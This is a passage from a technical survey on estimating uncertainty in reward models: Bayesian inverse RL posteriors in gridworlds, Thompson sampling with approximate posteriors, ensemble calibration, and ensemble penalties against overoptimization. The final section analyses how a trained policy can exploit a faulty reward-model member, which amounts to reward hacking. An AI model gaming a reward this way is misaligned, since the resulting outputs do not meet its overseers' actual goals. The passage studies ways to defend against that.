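In small decision problems, researchers can compare the widths of an approximate posterior with those of the exact one, which nobody can compute for a reward model built on a language model. One such problem is a gridworld, where an agent moves one square at a time and collects a reward that depends on the square. With a few dozen squares, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can sample from the exact posterior over the rewards, and a standard algorithm can find the best policy for any reward function. Bajgar and colleagues used this setting to measure the accuracy of two variational posteriors and the returns of the pessimistic policies built on them.

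The data are an expert's demonstrations instead of comparisons, but the likelihood has a similar form. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ on square $s$ and acting optimally afterward. The expert chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\kappa Q(s,a)}$, where $\kappa$ measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. With $\kappa = 2$ and two actions whose values differ by 1, the expert picks the better one 88 percent of the time. Adding a constant to the value of every action on a square doesn't change the choice probabilities, as with Bradley-Terry scores.

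### AVRIL and its single set of action values

Exact inference is slow because each candidate reward function requires a new calculation of $Q$, often thousands of times in all. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AVRIL to avoid this. It trains a reward encoder, which outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each reward, together with a single set of action values. For each step of a demonstration, from action $a$ on square $s$ to action $a'$ on square $s'$, the objective adds

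$$\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \;+\; \lambda \log q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big).$$

AVA, the version for language models, has the same three terms, with tokens in place of squares. Here $\gamma$ is the discount, and the constraint weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the reward implied by the action values must agree with the encoder's distribution $q$. Chan and van der Schaar call the joint optimization "theoretically suspect", because a set of action values corresponds to one reward function and cannot represent a distribution over reward functions.

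The constraint also narrows the distribution without any evidence. Take a square about which the demonstrations reveal nothing, with a prior variance of $v$. The action values are free to match the mean reward there, and the terms that depend on the standard deviation $s$ reduce to

$$-\frac{s^2}{2v} + (1-\lambda)\log s.$$

Their sum is largest at $s^2 = (1-\lambda)v$, although the correct variance is $v$. When $\lambda \ge 1$, the width shrinks to zero. AVA's widths can shrink in the same way.

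Bajgar and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a board with nine squares and a prior standard deviation of 66. At $\lambda = 0.1$, AVRIL's distribution was essentially the prior. At $\lambda = 0.2$, its standard deviation was below 0.2 on five squares where the correct value was between 40 and 64, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it was below 0.001 on eight of the nine squares. The formula would explain why the collapse starts at such a low $\lambda$ if their code counts the KL term once per square and the constraint once for each of the five possible actions. The effective weight would then be $5\lambda$, which reaches 1 at $\lambda = 0.2$.

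Chan and van der Schaar had also tried AVRIL on a gridworld, where its standard deviations were largest on squares the expert seldom visited. This suggests that AVRIL ranked the squares by uncertainty roughly correctly, but without a reference posterior the test could not show whether the standard deviations were the right size.

### QVIRL and correlated action values

QVIRL, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, puts the distribution on the action values and derives the rewards from it. In its general form, training works as follows:

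1. An encoder outputs a mean, a standard deviation and an embedding for each action value. Similar embeddings produce high correlations, so the values have a joint normal distribution.
2. The reward is the action's value minus the discounted value of the best next action. The maximum of several normal variables is not normal, so QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution of approximately the same mean and variance. For two independent standard normals, that mean is 0.56 and the variance 0.68.
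3. The loss adds the negative log probability of the expert's actions, averaged over the uncertain values, to the KL divergence between the reward distribution and its prior.

Because QVIRL models correlations between the values, it can leave their overall level uncertain and still predict the expert's choices. Suppose two actions have mean values 1 point apart, each with a standard deviation of 1, and $\kappa = 2$. If the values are independent, QVIRL's formula gives the action with the higher mean a probability of 0.75. If their correlation is 0.9, the probability is 0.86, close to the 0.88 for values known exactly. A method without correlations has to narrow both distributions to predict the choices equally well.

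### Accuracy of the two posteriors

The main experiment used 100 random boards of 8 by 8 squares. Each square's reward came from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. The expert gave five demonstrations of up to five steps each, so they covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. For each board, an MCMC method called ValueWalk drew 5,000 samples from the posterior as a reference. Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL two advantages. They extended its objective to cover every square, and they chose $\lambda$ on ten other boards to bring its posterior as close as possible to the reference.

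| Measure | MCMC reference | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coverage of 90% intervals for rewards | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals for the expert's action probabilities | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance from the reference posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |

QVIRL's coverage is weak evidence by itself, because the prior alone would also cover 90 percent of the true rewards, with a log density of −2.52. The better evidence is its small distance from the reference, in units of reward, and its log density, which is almost as high as the reference's.

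AVRIL's stated widths are too small by a larger factor on some squares than on others, so no single penalty coefficient can correct them. If its errors were normal and every width were too small by the same factor, coverage of 52 percent would imply widths about 43 percent of the correct size and a log density of about −3.9. The measured log density is far lower, at −7.57, so the widths on some squares must be well below 43 percent of the correct size.

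### What pessimism did to the policies

Bajgar and colleagues derived two policies from each posterior. One maximizes the mean return (the total discounted reward). The other maximizes the average return over the worst tenth of reward functions in the posterior, which for a normally distributed return is the mean minus about 1.75 standard deviations. This criterion applies to the return of the whole policy, so it takes account of errors that many squares share. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 that of the best policy, both under the true rewards:

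| Posterior | Policy maximizes | True return | Mean return under the reference | Worst-tenth return under the reference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MCMC reference | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| MCMC reference | Worst tenth | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Worst tenth | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | Worst tenth | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

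Pessimism may help even when the uncertainty estimates are poor. It raised AVRIL's true return by 59 points, from worse than random to more than a third of the way to the best policy. It likely helped because the agent can stay on one square indefinitely. At a discount of 0.9, staying is worth ten times the square's reward, so any error in that reward is also multiplied by ten. AVRIL's widths may have been large enough on the overrated squares to keep the policy away from them. Shuffling the widths among the squares would show whether the improvement depended on which squares had the larger widths.

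The other reading is that pessimism does not make up for a bad posterior. AVRIL's pessimistic policy still earned 34 points less than the QVIRL policy that ignored uncertainty. Pessimism lowered QVIRL's true return by 4 points, but this could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. Theory predicts a small loss when the posterior is nearly exact, because maximizing its mean already gives the best average return.

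A pessimistic policy should at least do better in bad cases, but switching QVIRL to a pessimistic objective raised the worst-tenth return under the reference posterior by only 0.7 points, while the mean return fell by 17. The same switch with the MCMC posterior raised the worst-tenth return by 2.2 points and lowered the mean by 4.4. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tail of the posterior less accurately than its mean. Checking coverage for individual squares would not detect this, because the tail of a policy's return also depends on correlations between squares and on any skew that a normal distribution cannot represent.

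Even the reference posterior overestimated its own policies. Its mean-maximizing policy averaged 112 under the posterior and 75 under the true rewards. Part of this gap may come from the normalization, which divides by a range that depends on the true rewards. The prior is also wrong because it gives every square the same reward distribution, whereas Bajgar and colleagues made the best tenth of squares on each board terminal, meaning that the episode ends there. The prior therefore gives non-terminal squares a 10 percent chance of a reward above about 2.8, which they almost never have. This error barely affects coverage over all the squares, but a policy optimized to stay on a high-reward square will exploit it.

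Pessimism can also penalize good policies when the posterior is right. The policy that is optimal under the true rewards scored −4 on the worst-tenth measure because it crosses squares that no demonstration covered. In a small example with one unknown square, the QVIRL policy that maximizes the mean takes a shortcut through that square, valued at 8.0 against 5.2 for the detour. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the shortcut's value to 2.7, so the policy takes the detour. This is sensible if the square is dangerous, but otherwise it gives up reward unnecessarily.

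### Which faults come from amortization

The gridworld results probably contain no amortization error for QVIRL. Bajgar and colleagues appear to have fitted the means and full covariance matrix of the squares' values directly, without an encoder network, which is feasible because the matrix has only 2,080 distinct entries for 64 squares. QVIRL's good coverage therefore supports its objective and its correlated normal family, but does not show that a network would output equally good widths for new inputs.

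AVRIL's main faults do not come from amortization either. The variance $(1-\lambda)v$ optimizes its objective even if every square has its own parameters, so a perfect encoder would output it too. The constraint weight causes the narrow widths. A separate fault is that the demonstrations affect the rewards only through a point estimate of the action values. On the nine-square board, AVRIL's action values stayed close to zero but still predicted the expert's actions, and the mean rewards stayed near zero as well.

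Bajgar and colleagues used encoder networks in larger environments, where no reference posterior exists. In the video game Pong, QVIRL's policy scored 19.7 points and AVRIL's scored −5.2, while a strong method that does not estimate uncertainty scored 20.0. QVIRL also assigned much higher probability to held-out expert actions than AVRIL did. These results measure the policy and its predictions of actions, so the reward intervals could still be wrong.

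The KL weight also becomes a problem again in the larger environments. On a small board, the KL term covers every square once, and Bayes' rule fixes its weight. In a continuous environment, QVIRL evaluates the term on a sample of states and multiplies it by a coefficient that the researcher must choose. Bajgar and colleagues recommend including states from the current policy in that sample, because training adjusts the posterior only where it receives data. A reward model could similarly include the policy's unlabelled responses when evaluating the KL term. The prior would need to correlate the rewards of similar responses, as QVIRL's does, so that the KL term does not erase what the model has learned about them from the comparisons.

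### Bandits with approximate posteriors

The gridworld test used data fixed in advance, but in bandit experiments, decisions based on an approximate posterior also determine which data arrive next. Most of these experiments use Thompson sampling, which draws one reward function from the posterior, takes the action that is best under it, observes the reward and updates the posterior. An action with an uncertain reward sometimes gets a high draw, so the method tries it. Researchers measure regret, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action.

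*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared about 50 versions of such methods on problems built from real datasets. Variational inference over all of a network's weights did poorly, with an average rank of 40. A network that chose the action with the highest predicted reward, without any posterior, averaged 29. NeuralLinear, which applies exact Bayesian linear regression to the network's last layer of features, averaged 22. On a forest-cover dataset, the variational method's regret was 58 percent of a random policy's, and NeuralLinear's was 30 percent.

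To find the cause, Riquelme and colleagues applied the variational method to a linear model, for which the best mean-field approximation has an exact formula. More training steps improved the results but never made them as good as the formula's. The number of steps mattered far more than the difference between the mean-field approximation and the exact posterior. A reward model trained once can be trained for longer, so undertraining is a less serious problem there, but it would return if developers briefly updated the model during policy training.

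The results for the linear methods also show that the best approximation depends on how it is used. The exact posterior had an average rank of 13.9 and the mean-field approximation 14.3. A third version, which kept the exact variance of every weight and dropped only the correlations, had an average rank of 33.1. Its independent draws kept combining weights in ways that the data had already ruled out, so it explored too much.

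In the earlier example with length and detail, this third version would give both detailed and padded answers a reward variance of 1.05, compared with 0.2 under the mean-field approximation. The excess variance on the familiar, detailed answers is a serious drawback for exploration, but a pessimistic penalty on padded answers works better with half the correct variance than with a tenth of it.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that a small but constant error in the approximate posterior can make regret grow linearly with time. Their construction moves a little probability from reward functions under which the best action has the highest reward to those under which it doesn't. With a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from the exact posterior to the approximation, Thompson sampling can keep choosing the worse of two actions about 10 percent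 of the time, however long it runs.

They also simulated two actions with true mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that favored the worse one. Multiplying the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5 increased regret by causing too much exploration. Multiplying them by 0.3 also increased regret, because the method settled on the worse action and stopped collecting the data that would have corrected the mistake. Occasionally choosing an action at random fixed the problem when the posterior was too narrow but did not help when it was too wide. Random choices also reduced the regret of mean-field inference in a problem with 50 actions.

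Later work showed that approximate inference does not always cause such failures. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, proved that regret in linear bandits keeps its usual growth rate, with a larger constant, if two divergences between the exact and approximate posteriors stay bounded. Bounding only one is not enough. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) had already proved a similar result for bandits without contexts. Standard variational inference minimizes only one divergence, so a good value of its objective does not guarantee that both are bounded.

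An amortized network can also supply the posterior. *PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that reads a whole dataset and predicts the next reward in one pass. The network's output includes the noise in individual rewards, but Thompson sampling needs the uncertainty about the mean reward, which the method estimates from how much the predicted mean changes as the dataset grows. If the mean typically moves by 0.2 when the data double from 100 to 200 observations, the posterior standard deviation after 200 is about 0.2. The method had the best average rank on the paper's nonlinear problems and on those built from public classification datasets.

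InfoRM, BNRM and VRM do not take their comparisons as input, so a similar estimate for any of them would require training it on datasets of different sizes. The regret bound of Tan and colleagues multiplies the approximation error in each round by the number of rounds left, so a constant error of 0.001 over 1,000 rounds adds about half the largest possible regret to the bound.

### Exploring and avoiding

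Thompson sampling seeks out uncertain actions and a pessimistic policy avoids them, so the same error in the stated width has different costs. Suppose option A is known to be worth exactly 1. The pessimistic policy values option B at the lower edge of its 90 percent interval:

| Estimate of B | True value of B | Correct width | Stated width | Thompson sampling's chance of choosing B | Pessimistic choice |
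|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 98% (69% with the correct width) | B (A with the correct width) |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2% (31% with the correct width) | A (A with the correct width) |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 69% (98% with the correct width) | A (B with the correct width) |

In the first row, Thompson sampling tries B, observes poor rewards and soon stops. A pessimistic policy with a fixed reward model chooses B every time and loses 1 point on each response, because no new observations lower its estimate of B's reward. In the second row, the narrow width delays Thompson sampling's first try of B from about 3 rounds to about 44, but the pessimistic policy loses nothing. In the third row, Thompson sampling loses little, but the pessimistic policy never chooses the better option.

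Riquelme and colleagues built an artificial problem, the Wheel bandit, that shows how large the second kind of loss can be for a method that needs to explore. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except that in a small share of contexts one of them gives about 50. Many methods with too little uncertainty kept taking the safe action. A pessimistic policy would do the same even with correct uncertainty if its data contained few of the rare contexts, so an approximation that does poorly on such bandit problems may still be suitable for a pessimistic penalty.

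The benefit of adjusting for uncertainty also depends on whether the adjustment is optimistic or pessimistic. Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, tested a bonus that favors reward functions with high rewards. It generally helped in linear and logistic problems, where posterior samples were accurate. With neural networks, whose samples were noisier, it tended to do worse than ordinary Thompson sampling and sometimes failed badly. AVRIL's posterior was also inaccurate, yet a pessimistic adjustment improved its policy by 59 points. An optimistic bonus favors options the model overrates, while a pessimistic penalty can rule out some of them even when the estimated uncertainty is wrong.

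## Held-out calibration: ensembles, variational methods and other estimates compared

Researchers can compute exact posteriors only for small problems, so they usually check a large network's uncertainty against held-out labels. In such tests on images and text, ensembles have generally done better than variational methods. Reward models are a harder case for ensembles, because the members usually start from the same pretrained language model and can inherit the same mistakes.

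### How an ensemble measures uncertainty

The usual way to build an ensemble comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train several copies of a network, normally five, on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different data order. They then average the copies' predictions.

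If member $k$ of a reward ensemble gives a response the score $r_k$, the ensemble's estimate and its uncertainty are

$$\bar r = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K (r_k - \bar r)^2}.$$

Suppose five ensemble members all give response A a 50 percent chance of beating response B. Annotators probably split evenly on such pairs, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If the five members instead give 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the standard deviation is 32 points. The members have learned different rules from the same comparisons, so those comparisons don't determine how likely A is to beat B.

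The arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores can distort $u$. If one ensemble member scores A and B at 2 and 1 and another scores them at 7 and 6, they agree exactly on the comparison, yet each response has a standard deviation of 3.5. Developers can avoid this by penalizing scores far from zero during training, or by measuring the spread of score differences.

### Why the members differ

Training can lead a deep network to many solutions that fit the data about equally well, and the random starting weights affect which one it reaches. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers from several random starts and measured how often pairs predicted different classes. They also drew variants of each trained network by four methods, two of which used normal distributions over the weights, as variational inference often does. The variants predicted much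 the same classes as the network they came from, even when their weights were far from the original. Networks from different starts disagreed much more often at the same accuracy.

A variational posterior that covers one solution misses the disagreement between solutions, which Fort and colleagues offer as the reason ensembles tend to do better.

The loss for a linear reward head on fixed features has only one minimum, so fully trained ensemble members would all end with the same weights even from different random starts. One remedy is to train each member on a different random sample of the data. However, a standard resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their deep networks worse.

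Another remedy pulls each ensemble member towards its own random draw from the prior. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this makes the ensemble approximate Bayesian inference. Suppose a weight in a linear model has a prior variance of 1, and the data are equivalent to nine measurements of it, each with an error variance of 1. The correct posterior standard deviation is 0.32. But each member's weight is nine tenths the average measurement and one tenth its own draw, so the standard deviation between members is only 0.1. For a weight that the data never test, each member keeps its draw, which gives the correct standard deviation of 1. The ensemble therefore ranks the two weights correctly by uncertainty but understates the uncertainty where data are plentiful.

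### Comparisons on images and text

Most comparisons use the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by stated probability and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|f_m - p_m\big|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, $p_m$ is their average stated probability and $f_m$ is the share that came true. If a model is 80 percent sure of 100 answers and 70 are right, that bin has an error of 0.10. A low ECE does not make a model useful. A reward model that gives every pair a probability of 50 percent has an ECE of zero if the order within each pair is random.

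Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested calibration on data that differed increasingly from the training set. For images they used 80 types and strengths of distortion, such as blur. The table gives the median ECE over the distorted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
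|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference in many layers | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Variational inference in the last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Temperature scaling divides a network's scores by one constant, chosen to give good calibration on held-out data. It worked well on undistorted images but much less well on heavily distorted ones. On an advertising dataset, its predictions on altered data were worse than uncorrected predictions. Dropout switches off random units and averages the predictions over many passes.

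Variational inference in the last layer was about as badly calibrated as an ordinary network. BNRM's global weights are also a mean-field distribution in a final layer, so they may be poorly calibrated too. Variational inference in more layers did better, and it was the best method on heavily distorted handwritten digits. But Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to train on larger datasets. They used the variational methods of 2019, and newer optimizers may avoid this difficulty.

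Ensembles were the most reliable method overall, and five members gave most of the benefit. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found the same diminishing returns on undistorted ImageNet, where the error rate fell from 22.2 percent with one network to 19.1 percent with five and 18.7 percent with ten.

Good calibration does not show that a method approximates the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested that separately in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, run on 512 specialized processors, as the reference. A single sample could take as much computation as tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The ensemble's predictions were closer to the reference than those of standard variational inference, but still clearly differed from it. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) reports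 that adding random regularization, such as dropout, to each member brought ensembles closer to the posterior in several settings.

A more accurate posterior does not necessarily give better predictions on unfamiliar data. Izmailov and colleagues found that their near-exact posteriors predicted surprisingly poorly on distorted inputs, although they recognized inputs from outside the training distribution well. A pessimistic penalty depends more on recognizing unfamiliar inputs than on predicting accurately for them.

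By 2026, the main practical obstacle to using ensembles was the compute they required. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still gives five members as common practice, with diminishing returns beyond that and compute that grows in proportion to the number of members. Developers of language models reduce the compute by sharing one pretrained model across members and training only small heads or adapters for each. This removes much of the random variation that made the older ensembles diverse.

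### Reward ensembles that share a pretrained model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether ensembles still work under these conditions. Their reward models scored summaries of Reddit posts and had between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They built each ensemble member by adding a randomly initialized final layer to a copy of the same pretrained language model, then training all the layers on a random half of the comparisons.

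The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated. But using disagreement between members to choose 4,096 pairs for labelling produced a reward model no more accurate than choosing pairs at random did.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human annotators with an oracle, a reward model trained on all the human data. They drew labels at random from the oracle's probabilities, so they knew the true probability for every pair. They trained ensembles on part of this data and compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13 percent of the variance.

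Even correct uncertainties would not correlate perfectly with the squared errors, since a response with a large standard deviation can have a small error by luck. If the errors are normal and their correct standard deviations typically vary by a factor of two, the rank correlation would be roughly 0.5, so 0.36 is less poor than it looks. But the oracle probably came from the same pretrained model, in which case mistakes inherited from pretraining would not count as errors in this test.

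Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar. To see the effect of shared mistakes, write each member's error on a response as

$$r_k - r = b + e_k,$$

where $b$ is the same for every member and $e_k$ differs. Disagreement measures only the spread of $e_k$. Averaging the members shrinks the $e_k$ part and leaves $b$ untouched, so in a large ensemble nearly all the remaining error is of the kind that disagreement cannot measure. If $b$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $e_k$ has one of 0.3, the average of five members has an error with a standard deviation of 1.01, but the ensemble states 0.3. The stated uncertainty is still useful if $b$ and $e_k$ tend to be large on the same responses.

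Adding ensemble members is unlikely to solve this problem. Gleave and Irving extrapolate from their curves to suggest that thousands of members might be enough. A variance estimated from three members has a relative error of about 100 percent, and one estimated from 42 members has a relative error of about 22 percent. If the correlation rose because this noise fell, most of the possible improvement has already happened by 42 members.

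Ensemble members can share even more of the model, which takes fewer computing resources. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three linear heads on one shared network, mainly for use in policy training, and took the lowest of the three scores. Probabilities computed from these lowest scores were too cautious, because confident predictions were right more often than stated. They suggest that disagreement between the heads may be more informative on open-ended questions than on summaries, but they did not measure its correlation with error.

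### Four methods compared in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, is the broadest comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models. It covers four methods:

| Method | What produces the uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|
| Small-network heads | Disagreement between 20 small networks, which all read the features of one frozen language model |
| Adapter ensemble | Disagreement between 8 adapters, sets of small trainable matrices added to the layers of one language model |
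| Dropout on a trained policy | Variation over 20 random dropout patterns in a reward computed from how far training changed each response's probability |
| Bayesian linear head | A Laplace approximation for the weights of one linear layer on frozen features |

The Bayesian head's uncertainty is $u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, where $z$ is the response's feature vector and $H$ is the sum of the outer products of the feature differences in the training comparisons, plus a prior term. The pessimistic guarantee of Zhu and colleagues uses the same type of uncertainty, which is large in feature directions that the training comparisons rarely cover.

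The ETH researchers started from two families of language models. Qwen3 is a general-purpose family with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 consists of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Because of the cost, the researchers tested the adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback (62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and tested on RewardBench.

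Each method gives every response an interval that extends a fixed multiple of $u$ to each side of its score. The intervals for two responses bound the probability that one is preferred to the other. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, and both intervals extend 0.3 to each side, the predicted probability that A wins is 0.73. The lower bound uses the lowest score for A and the highest for B, which gives $\sigma(0.4) = 0.60$. The upper bound is $\sigma(1.6) = 0.83$. In the study, a prediction counts as confident if the two intervals do not overlap.

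It ranks models by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. With $T$ correct and $F$ wrong predictions, of which $C_T$ and $C_F$ are confident, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}.$$

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the small-network heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. With the general-purpose models, the two methods that use frozen features did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can change the features during training. The frozen-feature methods improved greatly with the Skywork models. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the ETH researchers attribute to overconfidence.

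With the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, every method had an ECE below 0.1, and the corresponding error for the bounds was below 0.01. Across all models and datasets, the error for the bounds was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the small-network heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The ETH researchers had used calibration to choose the training settings, rejecting any with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on UltraFeedback. The low errors on RewardBench are not simply a product of this selection, because it is a different dataset.

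The Skywork models have more accurate features, which raise the share of correct predictions and therefore the ranking score, so their advantage may not come from better uncertainty estimates. All the heads share any mistakes that remain in the frozen features, and neither disagreement between heads nor the Bayesian formula can reveal them.

### What a low error for the bounds can hide

The study measures the error of the bounds by

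$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\max\big(f_m - \bar p_m,\, 0\big),$$

where $\bar p_m$ is the average upper bound in bin $m$ and $f_m$ is the observed share of wins. The sum increases only when the share of wins exceeds the upper bound. Lower bounds need no separate calculation, because a lower bound for A over B is an upper bound for B over A. If every interval is so wide that the bounds are 0 and 1, the error is zero.

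Intervals that are far too narrow can also pass. If every interval has zero width, the bounds equal the predictions. The test set contains each pair in both orders, so every overestimate has a matching underestimate and the error for the bounds is exactly half the ECE. A model with an ECE of 0.02 and zero-width intervals would therefore have an error of 0.01.

The Bayesian linear head's intervals, for example, extend only half of $u$ to each side of the score. If $u$ were the correct standard deviation of a normal posterior, they would contain the true reward 38 percent of the time. But $H$ omits the factor, at most one quarter, by which the Bradley-Terry likelihood weights each comparison, so $u$ is at most half the correct value in directions that the data cover well. The low error for the bounds is compatible with both the narrow intervals and the underestimated $u$.

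The ranking score penalizes very wide intervals because they overlap, but it can still be high when the widths contain no information. Suppose the predictions for 100 pairs are perfectly calibrated, half with a predicted probability of 0.6 and half with 0.95. If every interval has zero width, every prediction counts as confident and the ranking score is 0.35. If every response instead gets the same width, just large enough to make the closer pairs overlap, the score rises to 0.51. This constant width can be used only to identify close comparisons, which the reward scores already show, and a penalty based on it would not change the optimal policy.

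### Calibrated preferences and inaccurate rewards

A model's rewards can be wrong even when its preference probabilities are accurate on average. Suppose a model gives every pair in a group a 0.7 probability that annotators prefer A, with bounds of 0.65 and 0.75. In half the pairs, 50 percent of annotators prefer A, and in the other half, 90 percent do. The average is 70 percent, so both calibration errors are zero, but neither true probability falls within the bounds. The model puts every reward difference at 0.85, when the true values are 0 and 2.2.

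Checking a single pair whose true probability is 0.7 would take 84 annotators to reach a standard error of 5 percentage points. A gold reward model removes the need for these annotators, as in the oracle experiment by Gleave and Irving.

Large reward errors also barely affect the ECE when one response is much better than the other, since a reward difference of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 and a difference of 7 gives 0.999. But in policy training with a KL coefficient of 0.5, the extra two points multiply the odds of the higher-scored response by 55.

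Pooling prompts can also hide errors among responses to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem with confidence scores for reasoning in their survey of uncertainty in language models. Methods whose confidence matched average accuracy across questions often failed to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. A policy chooses between responses to the same prompt, so it needs uncertainty estimates that are accurate within each prompt.

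*RewardUQ* does not include an amortized variational reward model. It classifies networks that output a variance for the reward as estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, and it tests none of them. Its calibration metrics would also have trouble judging such a variance. If a reward difference is normal with mean $\Delta$ and variance $v$, the average predicted probability is approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

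A reward difference of exactly 2 gives a preference probability of 0.88, and so does a difference with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.8, once the probability is averaged over that distribution. Two models making these predictions would have the same ECE on such pairs, despite the large uncertainty in the second prediction. InfoRM, BNRM and VRM learn from comparisons through averages of this type, so only their priors and architectures can determine which of the two predictions they learn.

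The ETH researchers also chose not to train any policies, because the details of policy training would make the uncertainty estimates harder to compare. RewardBench is a fixed set of responses, none of which came from a policy trained against the reward models in the study. The image experiments of Ovadia and colleagues suggest that calibration on such a set may not carry over to the responses of an optimized policy.

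## Policy experiments with ensemble and last-layer uncertainty

Since 2023, several groups have tested uncertainty estimates by training a policy on a reward that is lowered when uncertainty is high, then having a stronger judge score the results. They mainly estimated uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble or from a formula applied to one reward model's features. Most of the reward models had 7 billion parameters or fewer and are now old, so the sizes of the gains are out of date. The experiments still show what an amortized variational model would have to achieve.

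### Disagreement among five reward models

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The starting policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled which was better. In a second version of the dataset, they reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained ensembles of five reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters per member. The members were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the examples.

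They tried three rules: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance (here the average squared deviation from the mean). Hahami and colleagues later derived all three from a single formula.

Suppose four members score a response at 0 and a faulty fifth member scores it at $a$. The mean is $0.2a$, so a policy trained on the mean gains by making $a$ as large as possible. A policy trained on the lowest score gains nothing, because that score stays at 0. The variance rule gives $0.2a - 0.16\lambda a^2$, which peaks at $a = 0.625/\lambda$. The policy therefore gains from raising $a$ only up to 1.25 when $\lambda = 0.5$, but up to 6.25 when $\lambda = 0.1$. If all five members overrate the response by $a$, every rule returns the full $a$.

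For best-of-N, Coste and colleagues went up to N = 12,500 (8.4 nats), which took about 700 GPU hours. The lowest-score and variance rules did not lead to overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The final gold score was up to about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model on clean labels, and up to about 75 percent higher on noisy ones. These figures cover all three rules, including the plain mean, so averaging seems to account for a good part of the gain. The comparison is also made at the largest N, where a single model may be well past its peak. The gain would be smaller over a single model stopped at its best N, which is the best-of-N equivalent of using a stronger KL penalty.

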